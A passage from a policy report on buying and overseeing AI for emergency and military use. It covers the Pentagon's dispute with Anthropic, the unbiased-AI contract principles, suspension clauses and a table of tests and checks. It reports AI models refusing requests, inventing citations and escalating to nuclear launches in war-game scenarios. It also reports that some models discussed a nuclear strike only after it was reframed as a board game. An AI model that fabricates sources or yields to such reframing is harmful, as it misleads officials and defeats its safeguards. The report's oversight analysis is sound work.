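The act treats some emergency software as high-risk, including systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which calls they answer first. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design for human oversight. The act also requires the people in charge to stay aware of automation bias. Software that predicts a fire's path and advises officials to evacuate a village is not clearly in this category, although a mistake there could kill more people than a late ambulance.

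These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Where rules exempt the armed forces, contracts set most of the limits on how they use AI. The biggest dispute over such limits was about what the military may do with a model it has bought. Klare reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government could then also forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products.

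The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to help during an operation. It gave evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused during combat.

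Anthropic replied that it was not a security risk and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about how AI should be used. It also denied that an immediate ban was the only reasonable option. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

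The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, because the law behind it required only a reasonable finding of risk. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malice. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

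The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the ban stands unless it does. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

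None of this litigation depends on whether Claude gives accurate advice. The Pentagon's worry about refusals is serious, and a buyer can measure how often a model refuses. Several models would not discuss a nuclear strike with Touchent until he presented it as a board game. A buyer could test the model on a few hundred realistic requests before signing, agree in the contract on which uses the company excludes, and keep a second model ready. These steps would remove most of the danger of a refusal mid-operation, but they would not satisfy a department that wants no exclusions.

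Replacing a supplier also carries risks. Claude's test results are weak evidence of how OpenAI's models will perform, so the Pentagon needs to repeat every important test. The State Department switched StateChat from Claude to an older OpenAI model whose training data ended a year earlier.

### What "unbiased AI" rules require

The other dispute over contract terms is about the content of a model's answers. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a language model. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards an ideology. The office's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025),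 also lists the documents sellers must provide, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of training, known risks and test scores. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Despite its political origin, parts of M-26-04 would help with the cases in earlier sections. Citing an invented study breaks its first principle, and stating confidently that an enemy is bluffing when the evidence is mixed arguably does too. Agencies may also ask for comparisons across languages and for test results on pairs of politically sensitive prompts, which could include the same crisis with the countries swapped. Touchent's results, in which Claude launched nuclear weapons in English but not in Japanese, are a good reason to ask for both.

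A seller can meet many of these requests with its own tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing this and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies that also follow M-25-22 can correct the first problem by running their own tests on hidden data, but M-26-04 does not require them to verify a seller's scores this way.

### Fifteen business days

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance that applies the two principles to its own purchases. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the memo went to the department's acquisition leaders. MeriTalk reports that if an AI system's answer seems to break a principle, the department can send the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a contractor that refuses to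 correct a fault. Military offices may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

This procedure suits recurring faults. If a model keeps inventing regulations, a notice creates a record, forces the company to investigate and gives the department grounds to end the contract. The notice could improve the advice officers receive next year.

The procedure cannot protect anyone from a wrong answer that an officer acts on within minutes. The contractor has fifteen business days, or three weeks, to reply to a notice. American forces would have struck more than 7,000 targets in that time at the pace of the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, about 340 a day. The period starts only once someone has noticed the error and written the notice, and the reply does not have to include a fix.

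Some of the worst failures would not qualify for a notice. The database entry for the Minab school was false, but the government supplied it, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. A recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike may be reckless without being untruthful or ideological.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's guidance covers national security systems. M-26-04 encourages agencies to apply its principles to these systems but does not require them to. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that DefenseScoop, which first reported the guidance, did not say how the Pentagon's version treats them. The 15-day procedure may therefore not apply to targeting software.

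Agencies that use a model for fast decisions need the right to stop using it immediately. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, put such a right into a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may suspend a language model "at any time". MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning about it. A system that works through several steps, such as searching documents, must also keep a summary that officials can inspect. This record would help investigators find out whether a missing or misread document caused a mistake.

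The right to suspend an AI system is useful only if a duty officer has the authority to suspend it and another way to do the system's work. An emergency office that switches off its only fire model may be worse off than before.

The clause also makes contractors responsible for models they do not control, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. Contractors object because most of them only build other companies' models into their products. But the agency has even less influence over the model's developer than the contractor does, and if the contractor were not responsible, nobody who signed the contract would be.

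### Whether strict tests cost lives

Companies and officials warn that heavy requirements keep useful tools away from the people who need them. Industry group CGP (2026) told the GSA that a draft of the agency's clause could have a "chilling effect" on AI use. Lyskawa (2026) reports that the Pentagon's broad wording could deter smaller firms, in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, wrote in October that organisations "hidebound by cumbersome processes" may not be able to dominate a war, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

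The objection is a serious one when people are dying because they lack a tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fire-warning program would save two lives a month in a county, and that testing it properly takes three months. Six people would die because of the delay. If there is a 10% chance that the program has a hidden fault that would kill 100 people before anyone noticed, and the test has an 80% chance of finding it, the test saves eight lives on average and is worth the wait. With only a 5% chance of such a fault, the test saves four lives on average, and the county should start using the program at once.

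Real agencies rarely know these numbers, but experience suggests the delay can be short. The National Hurricane Center and its partners tested AI models thoroughly before using them in forecasts, and still had them in use for most of the 2025 season, including during Hurricane Melissa. Greece began using Eva in the first summer of the pandemic, and could do so safely because test results soon revealed the program's mistakes.

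Other checks take little effort, such as looking up the references in the MAHA report or comparing the Minab record with a recent photograph. StateChat is the clearest example of a long wait. Security officials took about a year to clear it for sensitive material, but they spent that year on protecting data, not on checking whether its summaries were accurate.

These examples are successes and failures that somebody chose to report, and no study has compared lives lost to delay with lives lost to untested tools. Still, they suggest that an agency can approve a tool quickly if its errors will soon show and officials can correct them, as with border tests. They also suggest that it should insist on more evidence beforehand if a mistake may never come to light or nobody can reverse it. M-25-21 already allows much of this through pilots and waivers. An agency can also run a new tool beside the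 old method for a few months and compare their advice before it relies on either.

### A test, a term and a check for each case

The table gives the costliest likely failure in each case, with a way to expose it before purchase, a term that makes somebody responsible, and a check during use. The letters show where each entry comes from:

- **R**: an existing rule requires it.
- **R/P**: an existing rule requires a test, term or check of this general kind, but the specific version is a proposal based on the cases.
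- **P**: a proposal only. A rule may encourage it.

In the targeting row, R refers to the law-of-war duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. In the other rows, it refers to the US rules for federal civilian agencies, which require the general tests and monitoring only if the AI is high-impact. An army that builds its own software has no seller, so a standing order would replace the contract term.

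| Case | Costliest failure | Test before purchase | Term that assigns responsibility | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school | An outdated record puts a civilian building on the target list | Plant old entries in a test database and count how many the system flags (P) | The seller displays the date and source of each record's last check; a named agency keeps the records current (P) | A reviewer compares the site with recent images (R/P) |
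| Lavender | Thousands of civilians on a list of suspects | Measure errors at several thresholds, using people whose status investigators have established independently (P) | A named commander signs for the threshold and the errors he expects (P) | An officer opens the intelligence file on every name (R/P) |
| Nuclear crises | A misread opponent makes escalation look necessary | Repeat each scenario at least 20 times in varied wording, and score forecasts of the opponent's moves (P) | The seller may not change the model without notice and a new test (P) | The leader sees the sensor reports behind any AI assessment (P) |
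| Diplomatic advice | A summary omits an offer of talks | Count how many decisive passages from old cables survive in the summaries (R/P) | The seller reports material changes to the model (R in new GSA contracts) | An analyst reads the original cable before anyone proposes a threat or concession (P) |
| Hurricanes | The forecast is too weak for a record storm | Withhold the strongest storms from training, then forecast them (R/P) | The seller restores the old version if an update does worse in rapid intensification (P) | Forecasters compare the model with aircraft data and regional models (R/P) |
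| Evacuations and damage surveys | A district without data looks safe, so its order or its help comes too late | Replay a past fire with one district's data feed cut (P) | The seller keeps logs from which others can reproduce a fault, and provides support at night (P) | A second official confirms the area and the number of people before an alert goes out (P) |
| Epidemics | The forecast misses the start of a wave | Score live forecasts through at least one rising wave (R/P) | The developer saves every forecast with the date of its newest data (P) | Staff count each week how often the true number fell inside the stated range (R/P) |
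| Health policy papers | A false or misreported study changes national guidance | Ask questions that the document library cannot answer, and count the invented replies (R/P) | The seller must meet the truth-seeking principle (R for language models that federal agencies buy) | Software looks up every reference, and a second reader checks the claims that matter most (P) |
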